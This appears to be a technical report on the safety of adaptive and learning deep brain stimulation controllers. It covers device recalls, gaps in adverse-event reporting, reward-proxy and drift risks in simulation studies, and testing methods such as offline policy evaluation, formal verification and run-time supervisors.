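In the US, a recall can be a warning letter or a software update as well as the return of a product. Class I covers faults with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death, and Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm. All 14 recalls the FDA lists for DBS in the tremor category since 2021 are Class II. The newest, FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic Neuromodulation* (2026), concerned 31 adaptor kits with the wrong use-by date.

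The software recalls are more informative about how these systems fail. The Percept PC was the first implant Medtronic sold that combined DBS with BrainSense, the company's technology for recording brain signals. In November 2020, Medtronic recalled 12 of these implants because the patient's programmer could not connect. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Percept PC Implantable Neurostimulator (INS)* (2020) lists the cause as software design.

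Two faults in the clinician's programming software followed in March 2021. One affected patients whose old implant had used cycling, in which stimulation switches on and off at set intervals. When a clinician copied the settings to a new Percept, the screen could show cycling as on when it was off, according to Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021).

The other fault crashed the software when it tried to read the last records in a full event log, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *Medtronic Neuromodulation recalls A610 Clinician Programmer Application for Deep Brain Stimula*. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) told doctors that the implant kept delivering its programmed therapy. But a clinician trying to work out what the device had done would have lost access to the evidence. Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic issues EU safety warning for Percept PC deep brain stimulation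 implant* (2021) reported that clinicians had downloaded the software more than 5,300 times.

Later that year Medtronic recalled 3,302 copies of the same program. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Clinician Programmer Application (CPA)* (2021) gives only the reason that "a software anomaly may occur", so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the anomaly could affect treatment. A notice from Medtronic (2023) probably concerns the same fault. It describes trouble connecting to the older Activa implants and reports 14 complaints and no injuries.

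FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Percept PC BrainSense Implantable Neurostimulator (INS)* (2022) warned of a fault in the implant itself that left some devices unable to communicate with one or both programmers, so it might be impossible to adjust stimulation or turn it off. MassDevice's *Medtronic warns on some Percept neurostimulators* put the frequency at 0.044%. The recall's title includes BrainSense because it is part of the product's name, but the fault did not involve sensing brain activity.

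Inceptiv, Medtronic's closed-loop stimulator for pain, has a similar history. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) describes a sequence of steps during surgery that could permanently cut off communication with a new implant. In three of the four known cases, the surgeon used a spare device. In the fourth, the team discovered the fault after implantation and the patient needed another operation. Medtronic estimated that the four cases made up 0.057% of implants of Inceptiv and a related model, which implies about 7,000 in total. The public could not have calculated this rate from MAUDE.

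The FDA's list for spinal cord stimulators has only one Class I recall since 2020, Abbott's in 2023. Some patients could not turn their stimulation back on after putting the implant into a special mode for an MRI scan, which they did from an Apple phone or music player. Brusco (2023) reported that the recall also covered Abbott's Infinity implants for DBS, but it is not on the FDA's list for DBS in the tremor category.

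Recalls can also take years to appear. Medtronic wrote to doctors in July 2020 about spinal cord programming software that could not connect to implants, and the FDA posted the recall in September 2023. The same list of spinal cord recalls includes none by Saluda, which makes Evoke.

None of these recalls, notices or MAUDE analyses attributes an injury to a decision by an adaptive DBS rule, a seizure detector or a closed-loop pain controller. MAUDE may still contain such cases, but it has no field for control mode, so finding them would require reading the narratives in thousands of entries.

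### Testing the explanations for the silence

The simplest explanation is that few people have used adaptive DBS. If 5,000 patients used it for a year, one in 1,000 had a reportable controller fault, and half of those faults were reported to the FDA, there would be only two or three more reports on top of the roughly 3,400 the FDA received for the tremor category in 2025. But RNS has been on sale since 2013, so novelty can't explain the lack of clear reports about its detector.

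The definitions of malfunction and serious injury explain it better. When the Swiss tennis player's heartbeat triggered his stimulation, his device detected power above the threshold and raised the amplitude, as its specification required. One could argue that it failed to "perform as intended", because stimulation for Parkinson's disease is not meant to follow the pulse. But his doctors found the problem in the clinic, and a maker could reasonably conclude that a repeat would be unlikely to cause serious injury. The stuck thresholds in Berlin, which clinicians corrected by reprogramming, would probably not be reportable either.

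Someone reporting a failure could choose the code "Signal Artifact/Noise" for a contaminated recording or "Inappropriate/Inadequate Shock/Stimulation" for the result. Neither code shows whether the controller misread the signal or a wire broke.

There is good evidence that harm resembling the disease goes unreported. Dyskinesia was among the most common adverse events in ADAPT-PD, but only 104 of 17,617 reports in the FDA's tremor category mention it. Bennett and colleagues found none in their sample and remarked on its absence. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a trial records every complaint, while the law requires reports only of serious ones. Still, if a patient has an hour of writhing movements after a tablet and the neurologist then lowers the upper stimulation limit, the episode will rarely lead to a report.

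The claim that only the maker can read the logs is weaker. NeuroPace (2013) told RNS patients in its manual that their doctor could review the recorded data, and NeuroPace's *RNS System Programming Manual* (2026) describes a data system that opens in a web browser. The Berlin team found the stuck thresholds by reading the implants' records. A bigger obstacle is that the devices keep so little data. Medtronic's long-term records, for example, contain ten-minute averages, which can't show where a burst of power came from.

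Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined MAUDE reports on AI-enabled devices authorized from 2010 to 2023 and judged the system inadequate for assessing their safety. Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 such devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. Most of these devices interpret medical images, so they are only loosely comparable to stimulators. A radiologist can check the software's answer against the scan, but a neurologist can recheck a stimulator's decision only if the device saved the signal it was based on.

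### What a useful report would record

Suppose a woman using the dual-threshold rule falls at 15:10. Today, her report might contain the code for a fall, a note that the manufacturer found no device problem, and a sentence or two about what happened. Nobody could tell from this whether stimulation contributed to the fall, but a few more facts would narrow the possibilities.

| Information | Why it matters |
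|---|---|
| Software versions of the implant and programmer | Shows whether other patients with the same version have had similar events |
| Control mode, and any switch to the fallback mode | Shows whether the controller was in charge at the time |
| Thresholds and stimulation limits, with the date of the last change | Separates a poor fit to the patient from a fault in the device |
| Measured power and amplitude over the previous hour | Shows what the controller did and which reading led to it |
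| A short stretch of the raw signal | Helps distinguish brain activity from heartbeats, movement and electrical noise |
| Last medication dose and what the patient was doing | Shows whether the amplitude suited the patient's needs |

If the amplitude had stayed at its lower limit all afternoon, the controller could not have overstimulated her, though it might have undertreated her. If the amplitude had climbed to its upper limit while she walked, and the raw signal showed power rising at many frequencies at once, there would be good reason to suspect a movement artifact.

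Most of the settings are already in the programmer, and a clinic could copy them into the report's narrative now. The raw signal is harder to supply because continuous recording would use up memory and battery. A device could use less of both by saving a minute of signal only when the amplitude reached a limit or the patient pressed a button after a bad spell. The FDA already advises makers of closed-loop devices to build in data logging.

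Better reports alone would not be enough to calculate failure rates. Manufacturers would also have to publish how many patients have adaptive control switched on and for how long. Medtronic estimated how many implants the Inceptiv fault had affected, so a company can evidently produce this kind of figure.

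## What new risks come with a controller that learns?

A controller that learns can optimize for the wrong target, try harmful settings while it learns, rely on data that no longer fit the patient, and make decisions that no clinician can understand. The evidence for these risks comes mostly from computer simulations. The Duke team's trained network ran in patients for too few hours to reveal rare or slow-developing problems.

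### The simulation studies

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 use mathematical models in place of patients. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* presents SEA-DBS, a controller that decides every two milliseconds whether to deliver a pulse. An extra network predicts the reward for each decision, so the controller needs less training. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a network that sets the frequency and amplitude of stimulation ten times a second. Despite its title, the study did all the training on a "brain-on-chip", which is a computer model, not living tissue.

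*Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Gupta, Carter and colleagues, 2026) describes T3P, a method that uses no neural network and requires no training beforehand. T3P tries every combination of frequency and amplitude, discards those with the lowest rewards and gradually settles on the best. *Neurophysiologically Realistic Environment for Comparing Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Algorithms* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and colleagues, 2025) introduces DBS-Gym, a simulated patient for testing other people's controllers. The simulated electrode and brain can change during the test.

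| System | What earns a reward | Main result in simulation | What the simulated patient leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-DBS | Low beta power | Beta power 8 to 16% lower than with an older learning method | Medication, side effects and real disease progression, which a new random seed stands in for |
| Brain-on-chip training | Low activity at 1 to 20 cycles per second in the globus pallidus, low frequency and amplitude | 7% less of that activity and 31% less power than continuous DBS | Medication, side effects, changes in the electrode |
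| T3P | Low beta power, pauses in stimulation, low current | 47% lower beta power and 56% less power than continuous DBS, once the search had ended | Medication, side effects, realistic sensor noise |
| DBS-Gym | Low power at 13 to 21 cycles per second, low energy | With drift, one network cut beta power by 63% and another by 6% | Medication cycles, side effects, some electrical properties of the electrode and tissue |

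These simulated patients do not move, speak or have moods, so the simulations can show that a controller lowers a brain signal but not that a real patient would feel better.

### The wrong target

A reinforcement learning controller rewarded for low beta power and low energy use learns to choose settings with those properties, whether or not they improve the patient's health. A threshold rule also relies on beta power, but it only adjusts the amplitude between two limits set by the clinician. A controller that searches many combinations of frequency and amplitude has more chances to find one that lowers beta power without helping the patient.

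Suppose the reward is

−0.7 × beta power − 0.3 × energy,

with beta power as a share of its untreated level and energy as a share of the maximum allowed. The numbers below are invented. For a fixed pulse width and resistance, energy is proportional to current² × frequency.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude and frequency | 2 mA, 180 pulses per second | 3 mA, 80 pulses per second |
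| Current² × frequency | 720 | 720 |
| Energy, as a share of the maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Beta power, as a share of the untreated level | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reward | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Finger tapping | 40% faster | No change |
| Speech | Clear | Slurred |

The reward does not measure whether a setting helps the patient. If setting B lowered beta power slightly further, to 0.38, its reward would rise to −0.416 and the controller would settle on it.

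The published rewards have the same weakness. T3P scores each setting as

−0.7 × beta power + 0.1 × time without stimulation − 0.2 × current,

with each quantity scaled to run from 0 to 1. SEA-DBS uses beta power alone, although its paper says the reward also promotes energy efficiency. When average beta power *P* is below 0.35, the reward is

(10 × (0.35 − *P*))².

Lowering *P* to 0.25 earns 1 point and lowering it to 0.15 earns 4, so the incentive to suppress beta power grows as beta power falls.

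A controller that learns could suppress too much beta activity. In the T3P simulation, beta power ended at about 190,000 units, compared with 896,000 in the untreated parkinsonian model and 348,000 in the healthy one. Gupta and colleagues take a reading below the healthy level as a sign that stimulation has suppressed the symptoms. But Kuzmina and colleagues point out that clinicians aim to reduce excessive beta activity, not remove it, and that some beta activity may be "good". The simulation doesn't include movement, so it can't show which view is right. Continuous DBS can overshoot too. In the brain-on-chip model, it pushed the rewarded signal down to 1,360, far below the healthy level of 2,200.

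Designers can add penalties for known side effects. The brain-on-chip reward penalizes high frequencies because they can cause nausea, a weak voice and problems with eye movements. The researchers set the size of the penalty by trial and error, but their simulated patient can't have these side effects, so they couldn't check whether the penalty was large enough.

### How well beta power stands for symptoms

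Koeglsperger and colleagues attribute 17 to 20% of the variation between patients to beta power. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 to 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match, but the true figure may be lower. In *Beyond beta rhythms*, Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues (2025) pooled recordings from 119 patients and found a correlation of 0.24 for the lower part of the beta range, which explains only about 6% of the variation. They also found that stable results require more than 100 patients, whereas earlier studies had a median of 13.

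A controller relies on the link between the signal and symptoms within one patient, which may be stronger than the link across patients. A mildly affected patient whose electrode lies close to the source of the rhythm can have a larger signal than a severely affected patient whose electrode lies further away. Within one patient, the anatomy and the electrode's position stay much the same from hour to hour, so a change in the signal is more likely to reflect a change in symptoms.

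Some evidence for this comes from patients. *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology* reports on ten people off medication whose stimulation was raised step by step. Low beta power explained about half of the variation in how fast they tapped their fingers, in a statistical model that allowed for different starting points. *Modulation of subthalamic beta oscillations by movement, dopamine, and deep brain stimulation* likewise found, in seven patients, that suppression of beta power during movement was associated with motor improvement within patients.

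The finger-tapping result does not show that beta power is directly connected to movement, because stronger stimulation both lowered beta power and sped up tapping, so the two would be correlated either way. If there is no direct connection, a controller that tries new settings could find one that changes the signal without changing the symptom. *Suppression and Rebound of Pallidal Beta Power* describes a patient in whom beta power closely followed slowness when stimulation came from one electrode contact but not when it came from another.

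Gerster and colleagues found another reason for caution when they compared the two sides of each patient's brain: beta rhythms were no stronger on the more affected side. This is only weak evidence against using beta power to follow a patient over time, because each side has its own electrode, so placement can again affect the comparison.

### Trying out settings on a patient

To learn which setting is best, a controller has to try settings with unknown effects, and some will be worse than the patient's current setting. The Duke team limited this risk by keeping its random amplitudes within a safe range.

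T3P searches much more widely. It begins by trying all 31 of its settings for one second each, including one at 180 pulses per second with twice the amplitude that the study uses for ordinary continuous DBS. It then makes fewer and fewer random choices over eight more rounds. Depending on the chip, the whole search takes 43 to 94 seconds, which Gupta and colleagues call clinically acceptable. The beta power and energy results exclude this period.

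Changing settings every second may work in the model but not in a person. In the finger-tapping study, beta power had returned to its original level in only 60% of patients 13 seconds after stimulation stopped. A controller that changed settings every second would therefore often be measuring the after-effects of earlier settings. It could also miss side effects that take longer to appear.

T3P searches again whenever a timer runs out or beta power shifts by a set amount. A single search might be tolerable in a clinic with a neurologist watching. But if the timer were set to an hour and each search covered every setting, the patient would receive the strongest setting 24 times a day, perhaps while asleep or walking downstairs.

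Reducing the amount of practice is therefore a sensible goal. The networks that Kuzmina and colleagues trained by trial and error needed 2.4 million steps, or about six hours of stimulation. SEA-DBS trained on only nine seconds of simulated brain activity, divided into 150 episodes of 60 milliseconds. Each episode is too short to contain one full cycle of a rhythm of 13 cycles per second, which takes 77 milliseconds. Gupta and colleagues found that in their own model, recordings shorter than half a second were too unreliable to tell good settings from bad ones. SEA-DBS might need far more practice with a realistic signal.

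The rat experiment described earlier is more encouraging, but its algorithm adjusted only the amplitude, and a rat can't report that a setting feels strange or unpleasant.

### When old data stop fitting the patient

Parkinson's disease progresses, doctors change medication, scar tissue forms around electrodes, and the brain's response to stimulation can change. A controller trained on last year's recordings may therefore have learned a relationship that no longer holds.

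DBS-Gym is the most direct test of this problem. It represents 512 nerve cells as oscillators, which repeat a cycle at their own pace and pull one another into step. The position of cell *n* in its cycle, θₙ, changes according to

dθₙ/dt = ωₙ + (*K*/*N*) Σₘ *W*ₘₙ sin(θₘ − θₙ) + *V*(θₙ)*A*.

Here ωₙ is the cell's natural pace. The middle term is the pull of the other cells, where *N* is the number of cells, *K* is the overall strength of the pull and *W*ₘₙ depends on the distance between two cells. The last term is the effect of a pulse of voltage *A*. This effect depends on the cell's distance from the electrode and where the cell is in its cycle. When many cells synchronize, the recorded signal grows into a burst of beta power.

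To simulate drift, Kuzmina and colleagues changed parts of this system over 25 episodes. They shifted the cells' natural pace by 1% in every episode, weakened the electrode's connection to the tissue by 5% in every fifth, and moved the electrode in every seventh. The table compares continuous DBS with two standard reinforcement learning methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It gives beta power as a share of its level without stimulation, and energy as a share of what continuous DBS uses.

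| Controller | Beta power, basic model | Beta power, electrode away from the source | Beta power, with drift | Energy, with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous DBS | 20% | 34% | 30% | 100% |
| SAC | 27% | 36% | 37% | 89% |
| DDPG | 27% | 37% | 94% | 90% |

Without drift, the two learned controllers, DDPG and SAC, suppressed beta power almost equally well. With drift, DDPG used 90% as much energy as continuous DBS but barely suppressed beta power. A good result in a stable simulation is therefore poor evidence that a controller will cope with change. This matters for SEA-DBS because it builds on DDPG and its developers have not tested it with changes to the electrode. SAC suppressed beta power less than continuous DBS in all three tests, so its advantage was a modest energy saving.

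In a harsher test, both networks reduced stimulation as the electrode's connection weakened, even though the simulated patient needed more. Kuzmina and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't explain it. One possible reason is that a weaker connection also shrinks the recorded signal, which looks like an improvement in the disease. A continuously learning algorithm could make a similar mistake by treating a fall in beta power caused by scar tissue as an effect of its current setting.

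Real drift may be more gradual than in DBS-Gym, which compresses its changes into less than six minutes. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that the strength of beta activity is generally stable for months to years once the effects of surgery have passed, though it varies within and between days. Surgery can suppress beta activity for several weeks, and they advise waiting at least a month before starting adaptive DBS. The same delay would make sense before collecting training data.

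T3P handles drift by searching again for a good setting instead of relying on stored data. This avoids outdated training, but each search can expose the patient to bad settings. Searching less often reduces that exposure, but the device may then keep an outdated setting.

### What a clinician can read

A clinician can see why a threshold rule raised stimulation by comparing the recorded beta power with two thresholds. The Duke network reaches each decision through many multiplications, none of which corresponds to a medical reason. The brain-on-chip network is also hard to interpret because some of its six inputs, such as how closely a signal resembles itself over time, are unfamiliar to clinicians.

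Errors are harder to trace in an opaque controller, though such a controller isn't necessarily dangerous and stimulation limits can still restrict its output. If a patient's speech becomes slurred every afternoon, a neurologist using a threshold controller can check whether beta power crossed the threshold at that time and move the threshold. With a network, the neurologist could see the inputs and the resulting amplitude, but couldn't tell which change to the network would fix the problem without causing another.

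T3P is easier to follow because it keeps one score for each setting, so a clinician could read the list and cross out a setting that caused trouble. Gupta and colleagues simulated a patient who reported discomfort, and within 36 rounds the controller had moved to the next-best setting. They didn't test whether clinicians find the method easy to understand. The scores can also be misleading, since they measure the reward a setting earned and not whether the patient benefited. In the worked example above, settings A and B would have the same score.

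Once T3P has settled on a frequency and amplitude, it keeps them fixed until the next search. This makes it closer to automated programming of continuous DBS than to a controller that adjusts stimulation from minute to minute, which is part of the reason its behavior is easy to interpret.

### Mood and cognition

The target is harder to define for mood and thinking. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that beta activity has only limited and inconsistent links with mood, cognition and sleep, and describe adaptive DBS for such symptoms as still exploratory. They also warn that automated stimulation could affect mood, cognition and a person's sense of identity. A controller rewarded only for movement signals could not detect such a change. Family members might notice that a patient had become irritable or impulsive long before anyone connected it to the stimulator.

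A controller that used mood itself as the reward would learn slowly. If doctors needed two weeks to judge how each setting affected a patient's depression, trying each of T3P's 31 settings once would take 62 weeks. The patient's mood would also change for other reasons during that time, so one trial of each setting would not be enough.

Training a controller on a measure that gives quick results could encourage the wrong outcome. A controller rewarded for how cheerful someone feels in the first few minutes might favour settings that make the person elated and reckless. Reaction time is also quick to measure, but a person who answers faster may be taking less care. These dangers are still theoretical, because no one has yet reported a trial in which a controller learned by itself to regulate a person's mood.

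Patients' ratings could be part of a better target. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite recent studies in which patients reliably guided the programming of their stimulators by marking a scale. Ratings can capture discomfort that no electrode detects, but patients can't give them every few seconds, and a patient whose judgement has changed may not notice the change.

### Why learning may still be worthwhile

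Hand-tuned threshold rules, the alternative to a learning controller, also have serious problems. In the Berlin series, tuning took many visits, and some fixed thresholds left stimulation stuck at one limit or went out of date. Threshold rules also require exploration, which a clinician does by trying settings on the patient and watching what happens.

Learning could also use information that a single threshold ignores. When Gerster and colleagues combined low beta power with two other features of the brain signal, the correlation with symptoms rose from 0.24 to 0.47, and the share of variation explained from about 6% to 22%. An engineer could write a three-input rule by hand, but machine learning is well suited to fitting the weights to each patient. Koeglsperger and colleagues criticize much of the evidence for adaptive DBS, but they suggest that models trained offline could help combine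 several signals for each patient.

This favors modest uses of learning. A locked model that estimates symptoms from several signals does not explore on the patient, and it can feed an ordinary threshold rule whose limits a clinician sets. It would still be exposed to drift and could be hard to interpret. The case for letting a network choose the stimulation is weaker, because none of the four simulation studies compared its controller with the threshold rules already on sale.

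## How can a learned controller be tested before it runs in a patient?

No single test can show that a learned controller is ready for a patient, so developers have to combine several. They can use simulated patients to expose it to rare and dangerous situations, and stored recordings to help predict how it would perform in a real brain. They can also use mathematical proofs and a simple supervising program to keep its output within limits. Only trials on people, starting with short supervised sessions, can show whether it helps the patient.

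### Simulated patients

A simulated patient is a set of equations that computes a brain signal from stimulation. Developers can test a controller on thousands of simulated patients and add faults they would never risk in a person, such as a sensor that cuts out. How well the results predict the controller's behavior in a real patient depends on how accurate the equations are.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes how to establish a model's credibility. Developers check that the software solves the equations accurately, then compare the model's predictions with data not used to build it. They also vary the uncertain values to see how much the results change. These checks have to fit the model's purpose, because a model that correctly predicts beta power under constant stimulation may be wrong when the amplitude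 changes every two seconds.

Kuzmina and colleagues point out that researchers designed most models of Parkinson's disease mainly to explore how the disease works, rather than to test controllers, and that most aim to reproduce only a peak in the beta range and its fall under continuous DBS. Their DBS-Gym adds 15 features that earlier models left out, and they compared its simulated beta bursts with bursts recorded in patients. This comparison is a useful check on the signal, but it doesn't show that the simulated brain would respond to an unfamiliar stimulation pattern as a real one would.

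A controller can pass its tests on a model that is wrong. Suppose it raises the amplitude by 0.05 mA every two seconds while beta power is high. In the model, beta power falls two seconds after the amplitude is high enough, so the controller overshoots by one step, or 0.05 mA. If beta power takes 20 seconds to fall in the patient, the controller takes ten extra steps and overshoots by 0.5 mA.

Training can make this problem worse. A learning algorithm learns whatever earns the most reward in the model, even if that depends on quirks that no real brain shares, and the resulting controller would still pass a test on the same model. Using a separate, more detailed model for the final evaluation gives some protection, unless both models leave out the same thing.

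Testers can also score the controller on a measure it was not trained to improve. The model that Gupta and colleagues used can calculate an "error index", which measures how often the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, fails to relay incoming signals correctly. No current implant can measure this. A controller that lowered beta power but left the error index high would probably have learned to reduce the signal without treating the simulated disease.

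Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the actual device to a simulated patient in real time. It can reveal faults that a purely virtual test misses, such as a processor that sometimes finishes its calculation too late. Gupta and colleagues did part of such a test by running their algorithm on two small processors and measuring its energy use. A full test would also include the implant's own sensing and stimulation circuits.

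### Reweighting old recordings

Stored recordings come from a real brain, but they show only what happened under earlier controllers. Offline policy evaluation uses them to estimate a new controller's expected return, the average total reward it would earn if it ran for many sessions. For a new controller π, this is

*V*(π) = E[*G*],

where *G* is a session's discounted return and E means the average over the sessions that π itself would produce.

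Importance sampling estimates that average by giving more weight to old sessions that look like the new controller's work. If μ is the old controller, a session's weight is

*w* = [π(*a*₀|*s*₀) / μ(*a*₀|*s*₀)] × [π(*a*₁|*s*₁) / μ(*a*₁|*s*₁)] × …,

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the new controller chooses action *a* in state *s*. The estimate is the average of *w* × *G* over all the old sessions. This is correct on average, provided the developers know the old controller's probabilities and it sometimes made every choice the new one would make.

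However, the weights vary enormously between sessions. Suppose the old controller chose a low or high amplitude with equal probability every two seconds, and the new one would choose the high amplitude 60% of the time. Each high choice multiplies the weight by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each low choice multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A ten-minute session contains 300 choices. If half of them were high, the session's weight is about 0.002. If 180 were high, the weight is about 420, but only about one old session in 3,000 would have at least that many.

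A few very unusual sessions therefore determine the estimate. By a standard approximation, about 129,000 old sessions would provide as much information as one session with the new controller. A variant called per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point. This usually helps, but the weights on later rewards are still very unstable.

### Learning a model of the patient

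Gao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in the Duke study with a four-step method that trains a separate model on each patient's recordings.

1. An encoder network reads the logged beta amplitudes and stimulation, and condenses the session so far into a short list of numbers.
2. A decoder network learns to predict how that list will change after the next stimulation amplitude, along with the next beta reading and reward.
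3. The developers connect a new controller to the decoder. The controller chooses an amplitude, the decoder predicts the response, and the two continue until the simulated session ends.
4. The developers repeat this many times and average the returns.

The decoder also predicts a score for the whole session, based on the measurements the team took at the end of each clinic session:

*r*ₑₙ𝒹 = *C* × (hand-grasp speed + patient's rating − share of time with tremor).

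The team set *C* at 10 for three patients and at 25 for the fourth, whose symptoms were subtle. Adding *r*ₑₙ𝒹 to the ordinary rewards makes the estimate depend partly on how the patient felt and moved.

Gao and colleagues used the method to rank six controllers for each of the four patients, then compared the rankings with results from the clinic. The method generally ranked the controllers better than importance sampling did, and the controller it ranked first performed closer to the best of the six.

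*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same group, gives figures for each patient. The group tested each controller for more than 100 minutes and scored it on the patient's rating (50%), hand speed (25%) and tremor (25%). Their new method spreads the end-of-session score over the two-second steps, giving similar scores to similar situations, and then applies an existing method such as importance sampling.

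The table shows how well three approaches ranked the controllers. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means the ranking had no relation to the correct order. The last column shows the share of the best controller's score that a clinic would lose by using the new method's top choice.

| Patient | Importance sampling | Learned model alone | Importance sampling with the score spread over steps | Loss from its top choice |
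|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 4% |
| B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 2% |
| C | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 8% |
| D | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 4% |

The new method did best in every patient, but six controllers are too few for a firm conclusion. A random order would reach a correlation of 0.66 about 9% of the time. The small losses are also less impressive because clinicians had already screened out controllers that might cause harm, and several of the rest performed about equally well. The results support using offline evaluation to choose among acceptable controllers, but they don't show that it would detect a dangerous one.

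In the same data, a high total reward did not reliably mean a good patient score. In all four patients, the controller with the worst patient score had the second-best total reward. In patient C, that controller's patient score was 69, while the other five scored between 159 and 166. The paper attributes the negative correlations between reward and patient score to the rewards being penalties, but negative values do not by themselves make a correlation negative. Unequal session lengths might explain part of the mismatch, since every extra step adds a penalty. Even so, an evaluation based only on estimated reward would have favored some poor treatments.

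### Settings that are missing from the data

Offline evaluation fails when a new controller uses settings that earlier controllers never used. In this invented example, the log covers amplitudes from 60 to 100% of the patient's usual setting. The reward, taken from the Duke study, subtracts 1 point for high beta power and 0.3 for full stimulation.

| Amplitude | In the log? | Chance of high beta power | Average reward per step |
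|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 18% | −0.48 |
| 80% | Yes | 20% | −0.44 |
| 60% | Yes | 22% | −0.40 |
| 40%, as the trend predicts | No | 24% | −0.36 |
| 40%, in reality | No | 70% | −0.82 |

A learned model that extends the trend will recommend 40%, although stimulation at that amplitude is too weak to work. Importance sampling does even worse, because no logged session used 40%, so every session gets a weight of zero and the estimated return is zero. All real returns here are negative, so 40% looks better than any setting that was tried.

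More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help with settings that the data don't cover. Developers can forbid those settings or collect new data on them under supervision. In the follow-up study, the Duke team never let the amplitude fall below 40% of the maximum in one patient and 60% in the other three. This kept the controllers out of the range where they would have been least effective and hardest to evaluate.

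### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves that a statement holds for every possible input, not just the tested ones. The proof takes a few lines for a threshold rule whose last step restricts the amplitude to a fixed range, but a neural network needs more work.

Suppose a network has a single internal node. Beta power *P* ranges from 0 to 1,000, the node computes *h* = max(0, 0.004*P* − 1), and the amplitude is 2.2 + 0.2*h* mA. At the ends of the input range, *h* is 0 and 3, so the amplitude ranges from 2.2 to 2.8 mA. If the upper limit is 2.7 mA, the calculation shows that the network exceeds it whenever beta power is above 875. Ordinary testing would miss this if none of the test recordings went that high.

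Larger networks can be harder to verify because each node of a common type is either on or off, and a verifier may have to consider every combination. If the smaller Duke network used such nodes, its 30 nodes would allow at most about a billion combinations, many of which software could rule out quickly. The larger network's 700 nodes would allow up to 2⁷⁰⁰. Compressing a network therefore makes it easier to check as well as faster to run.

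A proof can also show that the output never changes too quickly. The Duke controller reads the last ten beta values, so each new state keeps nine values from the previous state and adds one. To prove that the amplitude never jumps by more than, say, 0.1 mA from one state to the next, a verifier has to check all possible sequences of 11 values.

These proofs concern the network alone. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that proofs about a whole feedback loop are often harder because they also need equations for whatever the network controls. One approach follows the loop for a limited time, while another divides its behavior into a finite number of regions, which allows conclusions about unlimited time. The paper's example is an aircraft that taxis using a network fed by a camera, and the proof covers only some of the possible starting conditions.

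For a stimulator, the equations would have to describe the patient's brain. A verifier might then prove that the stimulation amplitude settles instead of swinging between its limits, but the proof would hold only for that model of the brain. The verifier could not prove that the patient walks or speaks better, because no equation in the controller or the model defines better walking or speech.

### A supervisor around the controller

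Instead of proving that a complicated network always behaves, engineers can place a much simpler program between the network and the electrodes. In each cycle, such a supervisor could:

1. check that the signal is present and within the range covered in training;
2. move any requested amplitude outside the stimulation limits to the nearest limit;
3. slow any change that is faster than the clinician allows;
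4. switch to the fallback mode if the signal fails a check or the amplitude stays at one limit for too long.

If *a* is the requested amplitude, *L* and *U* are the limits, and *d* is the largest permitted change, the delivered amplitude *u* starts from its previous value *u*₀ and becomes

*u* = min(max(*a*, *L*, *u*₀ − *d*), *U*, *u*₀ + *d*).

If *u*₀ is within the limits, *u* is too, whatever the network does. This guarantee depends on the supervisor's code and the hardware working correctly, but a few lines of code are much easier to check than a network.

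Aviation has a standard for this kind of run-time protection. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) cites it in work on robots that people control with neural signals. Stimulators already have a basic form of this protection in the limits that clinicians set.

A more advanced supervisor predicts the later effects of an action before allowing it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "shield", which monitors the environment and blocks actions that would break a formally defined safety rule, even while the controller is still learning. A shield for a stimulator might block an increase in amplitude that is harmless now but could not be reversed in time to prevent harm. The shield needs a simplified model of the patient to predict this, and building one that includes the relevant dangers takes considerable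 expertise.

Neither kind of supervisor can recognize every bad decision. If walking produces false beta power and the network responds by raising stimulation from 2.2 to 2.7 mA, the amplitude stays within its limits throughout. Switching to the dual-threshold rule makes sense if the network crashes. If the signal is contaminated, continuous DBS at a tested amplitude would be safer, because the dual-threshold rule would use the same bad signal.

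The log has to record the amplitude the patient received as well as the amplitude the network output. Otherwise, the next round of offline evaluation will score the network on stimulation that never happened.

### Searching only where it seems safe

Safe Bayesian optimization deals with the risk of trying out settings. Like ordinary Bayesian optimization, it fits a statistical model to the results so far, but it also predicts side effects and rejects any setting that might be intolerable. A typical rule permits setting *x* only if

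*m*(*x*) + 2*s*(*x*) ≤ *h*,

where *m* is the predicted side-effect score, *s* is the uncertainty of the prediction and *h* is the highest acceptable score. Suppose *h* is 4 and the patient has tolerated 2.5 mA. At 2.7 mA the model predicts a score of 2.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, so the upper estimate is 3.5 and the search can try it. At 3.2 mA it predicts 3 with an uncertainty of 1, which gives 5, so that setting has to wait. A good result at 2.7 mA may reduce the uncertainty enough to permit 2.9 mA next.

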